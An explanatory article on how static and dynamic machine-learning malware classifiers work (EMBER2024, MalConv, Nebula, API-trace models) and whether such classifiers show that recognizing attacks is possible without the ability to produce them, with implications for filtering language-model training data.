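# Malware classifiers and whether detecting attacks requires the ability to produce them

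## What is a malware classifier, and what could it prove?

A malware classifier is a program that estimates whether a computer file is malicious. Its developers collect a large number of files, label each one malicious or harmless, and run a learning procedure that adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels. Machine learning is now one of several detection methods in commercial antivirus products. A classifier only returns a number for each new file and cannot write software, so it is a useful test of an old belief in computer security that anyone who can recognize an attack must also be able to carry it out.

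### Malware, samples and labels

*Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines malware as a program covertly inserted into another program to destroy data, run intrusive software or otherwise compromise the victim's system. The traditional categories are still common in everyday speech. A virus copies itself into other programs or documents, a worm spreads from machine to machine without help from a user, and a Trojan horse looks harmless but hides a malicious purpose. Much real malware mixes these methods, so the categories are less useful to defenders than they once were.

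Antivirus software has relied mostly on signatures, which are patterns specific to malware that analysts have already examined. Raff and Nicholas (2020), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification*, explain that this approach does not scale because each signature takes an analyst's labor and the number of different files is enormous. They cite a study of 100 million machines in which 94% of the applications were unique to a single machine. The hope is that a machine learning classifier will generalize, meaning that it will give correct answers on files nobody has examined. Researchers use "classification" for two tasks. Malware detection separates malicious files from harmless ones. Family classification assigns a file already known to be malicious to a malware family, a group of malicious programs that descend from shared code. One such family,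 Conficker, was prevalent in 2008 and 2009 and went through five major revisions. Detection matters most for the question of whether defenders must be able to produce attacks in order to detect them.

A classifier learns from labeled samples, which are files marked as malicious or harmless. Volunteers upload malicious files to public collections, and researchers catch their own with honeypots, computers deliberately left poorly protected so that malware will infect them. A representative set of harmless files is harder to gather, partly because ordinary software does not spread itself. Working out what one malicious file does can take an expert around 10 hours, according to Raff and Nicholas, so experts cannot label a collection of a million files. Researchers therefore usually upload each file to VirusTotal, a website that runs several dozen antivirus products on it, and label the file malicious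 if enough of the products flag it.

A classifier also needs a numerical description of each file, which developers obtain through static or dynamic analysis. *FDM* (2026) defines static analysis as examining a program's structure and metadata without running it, such as the text strings inside the file or the list of operating-system functions the program asks to use. Dynamic analysis runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and records its behavior, including network activity and memory use. Classifiers are called static or dynamic according to which analysis supplies their input. Running every file is slow and takes a lot of computing resources, so real systems often use the methods in layers. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) describes a design in which signatures and a static classifier come first, and only some files go on to dynamic analysis,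 which makes the final decision. Dynamic analysis on its own often does worse than static analysis, but it is useful for catching files that the earlier layers missed.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

The people who deploy a classifier choose a threshold, and the software treats every file that scores above it as malicious. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but raises more false alarms. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. False alarms are a serious problem in malware detection because harmless files vastly outnumber malicious ones on most computers.

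Suppose a company scans 101,000 files, of which 1,000 are malicious, with a classifier that flags 94% of malicious files and 1% of harmless ones. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) reports rates close to these for a basic static classifier on a large public benchmark.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 940 (true positives) | 60 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
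| Harmless files | 1,000 (false positives) | 99,000 (true negatives) | 100,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of malicious files that the classifier flags, here 940 / 1,000, or 94%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless files that it wrongly flags, here 1,000 / 100,000, or 1%. To judge how far to trust an alarm, the company's staff need a third measure, precision, which is the share of flagged files that are malicious. Here it is 940 / 1,940, or about 48%, so more than half of the alarms are false. If the company had scanned only 1,000 harmless files with the 1,000 malicious ones, the same classifier would have raised 10 false alarms, and its precision would have been about 99%.

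Two further measures, ROC AUC and PR AUC, describe a classifier over all possible thresholds. ROC AUC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate ("ROC" stands for receiver operating characteristic). Google's *Classification*, a teaching page on machine learning, explains that this area equals the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. PR AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall (another name for the true positive rate), so it averages precision over all levels of recall. Guessing gives a PR AUC equal to the share of malicious files in the test set, which is 0.5 if half the files are malicious and about 0.01 for the files in the table.

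*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) shows why the difference matters, using 20 items and a classifier with a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.4. With 10 positives and 10 negatives, its precision is 0.6. With 5 positives and 15 negatives, the two rates stay the same but precision drops to 0.33. ROC AUC depends only on those rates, so it stays the same too, and a classifier with an excellent ROC AUC can still produce mostly false alarms where malware is rare. Interpreting a PR AUC requires knowing the mix of files in the test. A PR AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing on a balanced set, but it would be about fifty times the chance level on the files in the table.

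### Exposure, recognition and production

"Knowing about attacks" can mean exposure, recognition or production, though arguments about attack and defense tend to treat these as a single thing. An attack artifact is something an attack uses or leaves behind, such as a malicious file, exploit code (code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software) or a record of a program's behavior. *Exposure* means that a model's training data included attack artifacts or text about them. *Recognition* means telling attack artifacts apart from harmless files, code or records. *Production* means making a new attack artifact that works. Code that resembles malware but does nothing when it runs does not count.

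Exposure to malware, the ability to recognize it, and the ability to produce it don't always occur together. VirusShare, a public archive, offered 41,680,896 malicious files for download when Joyce and colleagues described it. The archive can provide exposure to malware, but it can't sort files or write them. A malware classifier has learned from malicious files and can recognize new ones, but it can't produce them.

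The ability to produce malware can also exist without the ability to recognize it. Souppaya and Scarfone describe malware toolkits, some for sale and some free, whose simple interfaces let unskilled attackers create customized and highly capable malware. Whoever wrote the toolkit supplies the skill to make the malware, but the toolkit can't judge whether other files are malicious, and its user may not be able to either.

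Producing an attack doesn't strictly require exposure to earlier ones either, since somebody wrote the first computer virus with no earlier virus to study. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems can do something similar. They say many attacks come from the ability to reason about a system, infer its weaknesses and build an attack from first principles, without memorized exploit text. A penetration tester, whom an organization hires to break into its own systems, has normally studied past attacks for years and can both detect new ones and produce them.

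Recognition without exposure is the hardest combination to illustrate. Application whitelisting lets a computer run only the programs on an approved list. It can stop malware that nobody has seen before, and building the list requires no attack artifacts. But it blocks harmless new programs just as readily, so it doesn't distinguish attacks from other programs and falls short of recognition as defined here.

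### The claim and the reply

The belief that defenders must be able to attack has stronger and weaker versions. Jones & Bartlett Learning (2026), a textbook publisher, confidently argues for teaching students to attack, on the ground that the most secure networks will be those in the care of someone who knows how to break in. Its claim is about the best defenders. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks for security professionals, requires less, saying that a defender must know the techniques and tools attackers will use. A person can know these without being able to write a working exploit.

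Evidence from teaching is limited. *Evaluation of the Offensive Approach in Information Security Education* (Mink and Greifeneder, 2010) compared a course that included attack techniques with a classic defensive course and found a tendency in favor of the offensive approach. Even a large effect would have shown only that practicing attacks helps people learn security, not that it is necessary, since the defensive course taught security too.

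Zhuo and colleagues go further and argue that defenders must build AI systems with offensive skill. Their main reason is that current defensive tools look for flaws ahead of time but are poor at predicting how attackers will exploit them. They also expect that attackers with AI agents will soon be able to try thousands of targets cheaply. All of this could be true even if a system with no offensive skill can recognize a malicious file.

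A malware classifier can test the universal version of the claim, which holds that any system that can recognize an attack can also carry it out. A single counterexample would disprove this. The classifier would be one if it sorts files it has never encountered far better than chance but can only return a score, because it would then recognize malware without being able to produce it. This kind of argument is an existence proof, which shows that a combination is possible by pointing to one actual case.

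Someone could defend the universal claim that recognizing attacks requires the ability to produce them in a few ways. They could deny that sorting files by statistical clues counts as recognition. They could argue that the classifier may contain a hidden ability to produce malware that a clever user could extract. Or they could point out that the people who supplied the labels may well be able to write malware. This last reply replaces the original claim with a much weaker one, that someone with offensive skill must have been involved at some point in the history of every recognizer. The recognizer itself could still have no such skill.

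The existence proof does not extend to other kinds of defensive work. Telling malicious files from harmless ones is a narrow task, and in some other tasks defense and attack are nearly the same. Zhuo and colleagues describe a test in which an AI agent receives a software project's entire code, with no hint about which functions are vulnerable. The agent has to trace how data moves through the program, find the flaw, and construct an input that reaches and triggers it. A defender who does this to confirm that a flaw is real has done much of an attacker's work. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, makes the general point that a language model's ability to identify a vulnerability helps both the attacker who wants to exploit it and the defender who wants to patch it first. A malware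 classifier does not search for flaws, so its success is no evidence that a system could find them without offensive skill. Its success also doesn't show whether offensive skill would make a classifier's developers better at their job.

### Why language models raise the question

Pretraining is the first large stage in building a language model. The model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents and gains most of its general knowledge and skill. Developers then shape its behavior with further training.

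Because so much of what a model can do comes from its pretraining text, developers can try to limit its abilities by removing material from that text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of this method, lists several leading developers that have publicly mentioned efforts to filter harmful content. For cyberattacks, the obvious targets are malware, vulnerable code and leaked credentials. Developers considering such a filter want to know whether it would also remove the model's usefulness to defenders.

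If detecting attacks always required the ability to produce them, filtering a model's training data could never make it useless to attackers but useful to defenders. Malware classifiers remove that objection by showing that recognition without production is possible. They do not show that filtering can achieve it, because developers train them on large numbers of malicious files, often more than a million, and a filter takes away that kind of exposure. Zhuo and colleagues object to filtering because they expect a capable model to keep much of its offensive ability without the removed text. In their view, that ability comes from general reasoning and coding skill, and an AI agent with tools can look up during use what its training left out. If they are right, a filter could remove the examples that help a model recognize attacks and leave it able to produce them.

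## How does a classifier detect malware without running it?

A static classifier converts a file into a fixed-length list of numbers and combines them into a score. If any step in building or using the classifier involves writing software, it cannot serve as a counterexample to the claim that detecting malware requires the ability to produce it.

### The first classifiers

In the 1990s, IBM researchers trained a neural network to recognize boot-sector viruses, which infect the part of a disk that a computer loads first. The network identified 80–85% of the viruses it hadn't been trained on, with a false positive rate below 1%. But boot-sector viruses made up only about 5% of malware, and the researchers couldn't get the method to work on the rest. *Data Mining Methods for Detection of New Malicious Executables* (Schultz, Eskin and colleagues, 2001) applied machine learning to ordinary Windows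 and MS-DOS programs. It compared several learning methods with a signature scanner on 4,266 programs, 3,265 of them malicious. Each method learned from four fifths of the programs and classified the remaining fifth, and Schultz's team repeated this until every program had been used as a test.

One of the methods, naive Bayes, relies on counting. Schultz and colleagues extracted the readable text strings from the training files and counted how often each occurred in malicious and in harmless programs. In their example, "windows" occurred 47 times, 45 of them in harmless programs, and "*.COM" occurred 11 times, always in malicious programs. They treated the 11 out of 11 for "*.COM" as 11 out of 12 so that no single string could rule out the harmless class.

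To classify a new program, the method takes each class's share of the training files and multiplies it by the frequency in that class of each string the program contains. If a program contains only these two strings, the product for the malicious class is 0.765 × 2/47 × 11/12, or about 0.030. For the harmless class it is 0.235 × 45/47 × 1/12, or about 0.019, so the method classifies the program as malicious. If half the training files had been harmless, it would have classified the same program as harmless. The method is called "naive" because it treats the strings as independent, which they rarely are.

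Naive Bayes caught 97.43% of the malicious files it had not seen before, with a false positive rate of 3.80%. A version that used byte sequences instead of strings caught 97.76%, with a false positive rate of 6.01%. The signature scanner raised no false alarms but caught only 33.75%. On a much smaller sample of 244 files, Schultz and colleagues also tried a method that learns if-then rules. One of its rules flagged any program that used Microsoft's Visual Basic library. Such a rule may help sort a particular collection of files, but nobody could build an attack from it.

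In *Learning to detect and classify malicious executables in the wild*, Kolter and Maloof (2006) trained classifiers on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive bytes. Their 1,971 harmless and 1,651 malicious programs contained more than 255 million different n-grams, so they kept only the few most useful for telling the classes apart. Their best method was boosted decision trees, with a ROC AUC of 0.996. At a threshold meant to give a 5% false positive rate, it also caught 98% of 291 malicious files discovered after they had gathered their collection. This test included no new harmless files, so it could not show whether the false positive rate stayed at 5%.

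These early results were too optimistic. Raff, Zak and colleagues (2016), in *An Investigation of Byte N-Gram Features for Malware Classification*, rebuilt Kolter and Maloof's method with far more data. When they trained the classifier on the kind of public collection most researchers had used, it scored 99.1% on test files from similar sources but only 62.0% on files from an antivirus company, where guessing would score 50%. Most of the harmless training files had come from Windows installations, and Raff and colleagues concluded that the classifier had learned to recognize Microsoft's programs instead of malware. A high score on test files that resemble the training files is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can recognize malware in general.

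### The EMBER2024 dataset

EMBER2024 is a stricter test because the test files are newer than the training files. Joyce and colleagues gathered 3,238,315 files that first appeared on VirusTotal during 64 weeks between September 2023 and December 2024. The six file formats are 32-bit, 64-bit and .NET Windows programs, Android apps, Linux programs and PDF documents. They took 50,500 files from each week, including 30,000 32-bit Windows programs and only 500 Linux programs. Half the files of each format are malicious. They discarded near-duplicates within each week because a classifier could otherwise score well by matching a file to an almost identical copy.

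The training set contains 2,626,000 files from the first 52 weeks, and the test set contains 606,000 from the last 12. The remaining 6,315 are malicious files that antivirus products initially missed, and classifiers do much worse on them. All the files came through VirusTotal, whose antivirus results also supplied the labels, so the training and test sets still share some biases despite the split by date.

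Joyce and colleagues could not release the files themselves. EMBER2024 instead contains a numerical description of each file, its labels, and code for downloading the originals from VirusTotal, which requires an access key. Someone can therefore train a good malware detector on the dataset without ever having malware on their computer.

### From a program file to 2,568 numbers

Windows programs use the Portable Executable format. Each file starts with headers that the operating system uses to load the program. A table then gives the location of each section, such as the one that holds the program's instructions or the one that holds its icons. Some files also have extra data, called an overlay, after the last section. The pefile library parses this structure, and other code converts the result into a feature vector of 2,568 numbers.

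Joyce and colleagues illustrate the features with a fictitious file of about 8.8 million bytes. The table lists some of its values.

| Feature group | What it records | Example file |
|---|---|---|
| Byte histogram | How often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs | 67,647 bytes with the value 0 |
| Byte entropy | Which byte values occur in more and less random parts of the file | A list of counts |
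| Strings | Number and length of readable strings, and matches for 76 patterns | 43,473 strings, 31 matches for "crypt", 1 Bitcoin wallet |
| Headers | Settings for loading the program | 12 sections, compiled for 64-bit processors |
| Sections | Name, size and entropy of each section and of the overlay | Instructions: 115,200 bytes, entropy 6.29 |
| Imports | Operating-system functions that the program requests | CloseHandle and CopyFileW, among others |
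| Signature | Digital certificates that identify the publisher | 2 certificates, self-signed |
| Parsing problems | 88 kinds of error or warning from pefile | An invalid relocation table |

Entropy measures how evenly a stretch of data uses the possible byte values. If p(i) is the share of bytes with value i, the entropy is the sum of −p(i) × log₂ p(i) over all 256 values. It is 0 if every byte is the same and 8 if all values are equally common. The instructions of the example file have an entropy of 6.29, but its overlay of nearly 7 million bytes has 7.998, which suggests that the overlay is compressed or encrypted. Malware authors often compress or encrypt their programs to make them harder to examine. Many ordinary companies do the same, so high entropy is evidence of malware but not proof.

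The vector must have the same length for every file, although one program may import five functions and another five thousand. The software therefore uses a hash function to assign each function name to one of a fixed number of positions. Two unrelated names can be assigned the same position, but the loss of detail usually does little harm.

Computing the feature vector discards most of what makes a program work. Randomly shuffling a file's bytes would not change its byte histogram, but the shuffled file would not run. The import features record that a program requests a function for copying files, but not what it copies or when.

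pefile can't parse Android, Linux or PDF files, so for these only the 696 numbers covering general properties, byte statistics and strings can be nonzero. Classifiers that Joyce and colleagues trained on this reduced list were given no information about how these files are organized, but still reached a ROC AUC of 0.9933 for Linux programs, 0.9912 for PDFs and 0.9868 for Android apps.

### Fitting the trees

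A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one number in the feature vector with a cutoff. The answer determines which test comes next. Each path ends in a leaf, which holds a number, and a boosted model adds up the numbers from many trees. Joyce and colleagues used LightGBM, a widely used program for fitting boosted trees, to build 500 trees with up to 64 leaves each. They did not tune these settings because they wanted a baseline for others to improve on.

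The sum for a file, F, can be any positive or negative number. The model converts it into an estimated probability that the file is malicious, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−F)). A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. During training, the logistic loss measures how wrong each estimate is. It equals −ln(p) for a malicious file and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one. For a malicious file, the loss is about 0.01 if the estimate is 0.99 and about 4.6 if the estimate is 0.01, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

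LightGBM adds one tree at a time, and each new tree corrects the errors of the sum so far, F. A file's error is its label (1 for malicious, 0 for harmless) minus p, the predicted probability that it is malicious. Changing each file's F in proportion to its error reduces the loss fastest. To build a tree, LightGBM tries many features and cutoffs and picks the test that best separates files with positive errors from files with negative ones. It then keeps splitting the resulting groups in the same way, each time choosing the split that reduces the loss most, until the tree has 64 leaves.

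The fictitious file from the table serves as an example. The tree below, its cutoffs, and its 10,000 training files, half of them malicious, are also invented.

| Test | Example file | Training files on the same path | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 10,000 | 5,000 (50%) |
| Is the overlay's entropy above 7.5? | Yes, 7.998 | 3,000 | 2,200 (73%) |
| Is the certificate self-signed? | Yes | 1,400 | 1,160 (83%) |
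| Does "crypt" match more than 10 times? | Yes, 31 | 1,000 | 900 (90%) |

Before the first tree, p is 0.5 for every file, so each malicious file has an error of +0.5 and each harmless one an error of −0.5. The errors in the last leaf add up to 900 × 0.5 − 100 × 0.5 = 400. LightGBM divides this by the sum of p × (1 − p) over the same files, which is 1,000 × 0.25 = 250, and gets 1.6. It then shrinks the result, here by a factor of 10 to 0.16, so that no single tree has too much influence. Every file that reaches this leaf then has an estimated probability of 0.54 of being malicious.

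LightGBM fits the second tree to the updated errors. The 900 malicious files in that leaf now have errors of +0.46, and the 100 harmless ones −0.54. The harmless files count slightly more than before, and the second tree may find a test that separates them from the malicious ones, such as one on the size of a section. After a few hundred rounds, most files have errors close to zero, and the remaining trees mainly adjust the estimates for difficult cases. If the example file's 500 numbers add up to 2.9, its final probability is about 0.95.

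The fitting procedure adjusts the model only to match the files' labels. It never compares the model's output with a program, and information about how malware works improves the fit only if it helps sort the files. The finished classifier consists of at most 31,500 tests and 32,000 leaf numbers.

### Choosing the threshold

Developers usually set the threshold by scoring many harmless files and picking the value that an acceptable share of them exceeds. On the EMBER2024 test set, a 1% false positive rate means flagging 3,030 of the 303,000 harmless files. At that threshold, the classifier catches 94.48% of the malicious files, or about 286,000 of 303,000. All of these files first appeared after the training period, so the classifier can recognize malware that was not in its training data.

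Joyce and colleagues report two ROC AUC values for this classifier, 0.9949 in their description of its training and 0.9969 in a later table of results. Both are close to 1, the score for a perfect ranking.

The 94.48% figure comes from a curve that Joyce and colleagues computed on the test files themselves. A company has to choose its threshold before it knows what files will arrive. In *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026) chose a threshold for a different classifier that gave a 1% false positive rate on one group of files. On a separate test group, the rate was 1.45%.

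In the earlier example, about 1% of the company's files were malicious, and about half the alarms were correct. If malware were ten times rarer, 1,000 of every 1,000,000 files would be malicious. EMBER2024's classifier would flag about 945 of them, along with 1% of the 999,000 harmless files, or 9,990. Only 945 of its 10,935 alarms, about 8.6%, would be correct. On the same files, the best byte-sequence method of 2001 would raise about 60,000 false alarms, and only 1.6% of its alarms would be correct.

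For half the alarms to be right, the classifier would have to catch the same 945 files with a false positive rate of about 0.095%. Joyce and colleagues note that many uses of malware detection require rates below 0.1%, and a classifier held to such a rate can miss a lot of malware. Basciano and colleagues' best system caught 59.15% of malicious files at a false positive rate of 0.1%. On the same million files, it would raise about 592 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

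The alarms are useful even when most of them are wrong. Malicious files make up 0.1% of the million files but 8.6% of the flagged ones, so a slower second check can examine only about 11,000 files and still find nearly all the malware. The false alarms matter for deciding how to use a classifier, but they don't show that it is bad at recognizing malware. The flagged group has 86 times the usual share of malicious files, which is far better than chance.

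### Networks that read raw bytes

Boosted trees depend on experts who decided which properties of a file to measure, and these experts may have built their understanding of attacks into the features. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) tried to do without this expertise in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*. Their neural network, MalConv, takes up to about two million raw bytes of a program, with no parsing.

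MalConv first converts each byte value into a short list of numbers that it adjusts during training. It then applies 128 filters to successive blocks of 500 bytes, and each filter produces a high number where a block matches the pattern it has learned. The network keeps only each filter's highest number from anywhere in the file, and its last layers combine these 128 numbers into a score. At most 128 blocks, or 64,000 bytes, therefore determine the score of a file of two million bytes. Keeping only the highest numbers suits malware detection because an attacker may hide a small amount of malicious code inside a large, otherwise ordinary program.

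Raff and colleagues trained MalConv on 400,000 files and tested it on two collections from different sources. Its ROC AUC was 0.985 on one and 0.958 on the other. Training it on two million files took a month on eight graphics processors and gave about 0.98 on both. About 60% of the network's highest values came from the file header, and others came from the instructions, so the network used some program code.

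Raff and colleagues write that MalConv is difficult to train because it receives only one correction per file, based on whether the file was malicious. A network that translates text or generates audio learns to predict the next word or byte, so it receives a correction at almost every position in its training data. This difference also bears on whether MalConv could write software, since it is never trained to predict the next byte and outputs only a score.

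Later networks improved on MalConv. According to *Delphi Scanner* (2026), a successor, MalConv2, removed the limit on file length. Eljamal and Hendawi (2026), in *Bytes to Threats*, used a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on the first 50,000 bytes of each file. It classified 98.35% of the test files correctly with a false positive rate of 1.94%, against 95.71% and 3.56% for MalConv. Giving it four times as many bytes added less than half a percentage point to its accuracy. On files with an entropy above 7, it missed only 0.08% of the malicious ones but wrongly flagged 14.24% of the harmless ones. It seems to have treated high entropy as a strong sign of malware, which would make it more likely to flag harmless programs that are compressed.

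Eljamal and Hendawi did not compare their network with boosted trees, which other comparisons favor. *EMBER* (2018), which introduced the first version of the dataset, found that LightGBM with default settings outperformed MalConv. *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026) compared several tree methods on the older EMBER features and found boosting the most reliable, although accuracy dropped when the test files came from a different dataset.

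The most thorough comparison, *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), trained 30 detectors on the same files from 2017 or earlier. It used the F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate into a number between 0 and 1. Boosted trees and MalConv both scored 0.99 on test files from the same period. On files from 2019 to 2022, the trees scored 0.78 and MalConv 0.52. The dates come from timestamps inside the files, which attackers can falsify, but Ponte and colleagues removed the implausible ones. MalConv took about 0.02 seconds per file on an ordinary processor, compared with 0.14 seconds for the trees, including the time to compute their features.

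Expert knowledge about file formats helps, especially as malware changes, but it is knowledge of how Windows programs are organized and which properties are worth measuring. MalConv doesn't use this knowledge and still detects malware far better than chance, at least on files from around the time of its training data.

Some recent detectors are less clear examples of systems that can recognize malware but not write it. Basciano and colleagues mention a project by Kurlandski and others that pretrained language models on the bytes and code of about 800,000 programs and produced detectors with a ROC AUC of up to 0.996. That pretraining would normally have involved predicting pieces of malware, so such a detector might retain some ability to write it, even if its developers only use it to produce a score.

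The detectors that Basciano and colleagues tested raise a similar problem. These "decision models", which first appeared in September 2026, take a text and a question with fixed answers and return a probability for each answer without generating text. The study's main model, CLM-8B, is built on Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model that can write code. Basciano and colleagues gave the models a written description of each file's sections, imports, capabilities and strings.

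Thirteen models asked directly whether the file was malicious had ROC AUCs from 0.40, which is worse than guessing, to 0.86. Asking 32 narrower questions about the file's behavior and training boosted trees to combine the answers raised every model's score. The best system, which also used CLM-8B's internal representation of the text, reached 0.9946. A classifier trained only on the facts in the description, with no language model, reached 0.9901.

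In an earlier experiment by Chawla and Prasad, which Basciano and colleagues also describe, language models classified Windows programs as malicious or benign by reading reconstructed source code. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, was correct 80.1% of the time, while boosted trees were correct 98.5% of the time. Newer models may do better, but in that comparison the system that could write software was less accurate at detecting malware.

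## How does a classifier detect malware from its behavior?

A dynamic classifier scores a record of what a program did while it ran. Malware authors can change most of what a static classifier measures by compressing or encrypting a file, without changing the program's behavior. Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trident* that changing the behavior is much harder, because the malware still has to achieve its purpose. Encrypted malware also has to decrypt itself before running, so dynamic analysis can reveal parts of an attack that static analysis misses.

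### Recording a program's behavior

A sandbox is usually a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one. Analysts run the file there for a few minutes while monitoring software logs its behavior, then restore the machine to its earlier state. The software typically logs application programming interface (API) calls, which are the program's requests for services such as opening a file or starting another program. Some tools instead log system calls, which are lower-level requests to the core of the operating system. The log also includes network connections and changes to the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. Researchers call this log a trace.

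*Demystifying Feature Engineering in Malware Analysis of API Call Sequences* (Qu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows a typical entry from a trace of a program's API calls. In it, the program asks Windows where to find CryptDeriveKey, a function that creates encryption keys. This is weak evidence of malware by itself, since plenty of ordinary software encrypts data. The entry also contains two memory addresses, which change from one run to the next. Qu and colleagues found that neural networks trained on such traces often relied on values like these, which mean little to a human analyst.

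A sandbox run can take five minutes or more per file, according to Saul and colleagues. Some developers therefore use an emulator, which imitates only parts of an operating system. It is faster than a full sandbox but less realistic.

### From a trace to a score

The simplest way to turn a trace into a feature vector is to count how often each call occurs. Counting discards the order of events, which can matter. For example, ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, reads a document, writes a scrambled copy and deletes the original, then does the same to the next document.

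A recurrent neural network processes a trace one event at a time and carries some numbers forward as memory. The invented network below has one memory number, m, and a running score, F, which starts at −3. Each event halves m, and reading or writing a file then adds 1 to it. Deleting a file raises F by twice the value m had before the deletion.

| Event | m before | Change in F | F after | m after |
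|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read report.docx | 0 | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| Write report.docx.locked | 1 | 0 | −3 | 1.5 |
| Delete report.docx | 1.5 | +3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Read budget.xlsx | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 1.375 |
| Write budget.xlsx.locked | 1.375 | 0 | 0 | 1.6875 |
| Delete budget.xlsx | 1.6875 | +3.375 | 3.375 | 0.84 |

The formula from the previous section converts the final F into a probability of 0.97 that the program is malicious. A backup program might delete two old backups, then read the two documents and write a copy of each. Its trace also contains two reads, two writes and two deletions, so a classifier that only counts events could not tell the programs apart. But m is still 0 when the deletions happen, so F stays at −3 and the probability is 0.05. A real recurrent network carries many more numbers and learns its weights in training, whereas the weights here were invented.

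The order of calls often helps less than this example suggests. Merilehto (2026), in *Malware Detection based on API Calls*, repeated an earlier study of traces from 330,105 malicious and 10,000 harmless programs, which recorded calls to 59 Windows functions. A classifier that used only how many times each function was called had an F1 score of 0.87. Counting pairs of consecutive calls gave the same score, and counting runs of three gave 0.71, probably because most of the thousands of different runs were rare. Using more than the first 2,500 calls did not improve the result.

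These F1 scores measure how well the classifier identified harmless programs, because the study treated "harmless" as the positive class. The best version labeled about 17% of the harmless programs as malicious. Only about 3% of the training programs were harmless, which may explain why it did much worse on them than on malware. Counts and sequences also share a limitation, because flattening a trace into a list of features loses the relationships between the things in it, such as which process created which file (*What Malware Actually Does*, 2026).

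### MtNet and Nebula

In *MtNet*, Huang and Stokes (2016) trained a behavior classifier on 4.5 million files from Microsoft and tested it on another 2 million. They ran the files in a modified antivirus engine that emulates just enough of Windows for a program to start running. They represented each file as 50,000 yes-or-no features. Some recorded whether the program made a particular call with a particular argument, and others whether it made three particular calls in a row. A third group recorded text that appeared in memory during the run, most of which the program had unpacked from a compressed or encrypted form.

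MtNet has two outputs. One estimates whether the file is malicious, and the other assigns it to one of 100 classes, 98 of which are malware families. Training the network on both tasks made it slightly better at detecting malicious files. On that task, it misclassified 0.358% of the 2 million test files, or about 7,150. Huang and Stokes drew the training and test files at random from one collection and ran them all through the same version of the engine, so they expected worse results in everyday use.

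*Nebula* (Trizna, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) describes a transformer that processes the behavior report as text. Software first strips the report down to API calls and file, network and registry activity, and replaces values that vary arbitrarily, such as exact internet addresses, with general labels. It then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps the first 512. The transformer converts each token into a list of numbers that also encodes its position. In a step called self-attention, it updates each token's numbers with a weighted average of the numbers of nearby tokens, using weights that depend on the tokens themselves. The numbers for a deletion can therefore reflect the file that the program wrote just before it. A small final network turns the result into a score.

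Trizna and colleagues trained Nebula on about 99,000 reports from January 2022 and tested it on 27,500 from that April. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the best version caught 57% of the malicious programs, compared with 42.5% for the next-best system. With cleaned reports, the F1 score fell from 0.98 on reports from the training period to 0.91 on the later ones. Without cleaning, it fell from 0.99 to 0.75. On a different dataset that contained only API calls, a simpler network that used just the call names caught more malware than Nebula.

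Dynamic analysis exposes a classifier to more of an attack than static analysis does. MtNet's training data included text that malware had hidden until it ran, and Nebula's included the files that malware touched and the servers it tried to reach. Although the sandbox runs malware, it only runs files that somebody else has written, and the classifier receives only a trace of what each file did. The trace might record that the program deleted a document, but it leaves out most of the instructions that made the program work. A skilled programmer could study such a trace and write a similar program, but MtNet can only return probabilities and Nebula a score.

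One of Trizna and colleagues' experiments comes closer to generation. They first trained the network to predict the next token in 80% of the reports, without labels, and then trained it on the other 20% with labels. It detected nearly as much malware as a version trained on all the labels. A network that predicts the next token in these reports can also generate text resembling them. A made-up report of an attack is not a working program, so even this network did not learn to produce malware.

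### From the sandbox to real computers

Antivirus software on a customer's computer usually can't wait for a sandbox to finish, so it has to judge a program by what it does on that computer. In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether classifiers trained on sandbox traces can do this. They used about a million traces that an antivirus company had recorded on its customers' computers in 2018, from about 900 malicious and 25,000 harmless programs. They also collected traces of about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 harmless programs from two commercial sandboxes. They trained the classifiers on programs first seen before April 2018 and tested them on later ones.

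| Source of training traces | Source of test traces | Malware caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | About 95% |
| Sandbox | Real computers | About 17% |
| Real computers | Real computers | About 49% |

The figures for real computers come from the best of three designs. Nebula's design, one of the other two, caught at most about 13% of the malware on real computers after training in a sandbox.

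Part of the drop occurred because the programs were harder to classify. The company's earlier checks had already handled the easy ones, so the behavior classifier received only the rest. When Kaya and colleagues gave the sandbox test the same mix of malware families as the real computers, the detection rate fell from 93% to 63%. The harmless programs were also harder to classify. Many were updates to Microsoft's own antivirus software, which makes sensitive changes to a computer, and one classifier gave them about two and a half times the average score for harmless programs.

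Programs also behave differently on different machines. The launcher for the game platform Roblox may download files or start a game, depending on what the user clicks. In one of two sandboxes it only downloaded files, and in the other it created a log file and stopped, probably because it had no internet connection. Neither trace showed a game starting, so a classifier trained on the two traces had no examples of that behavior.

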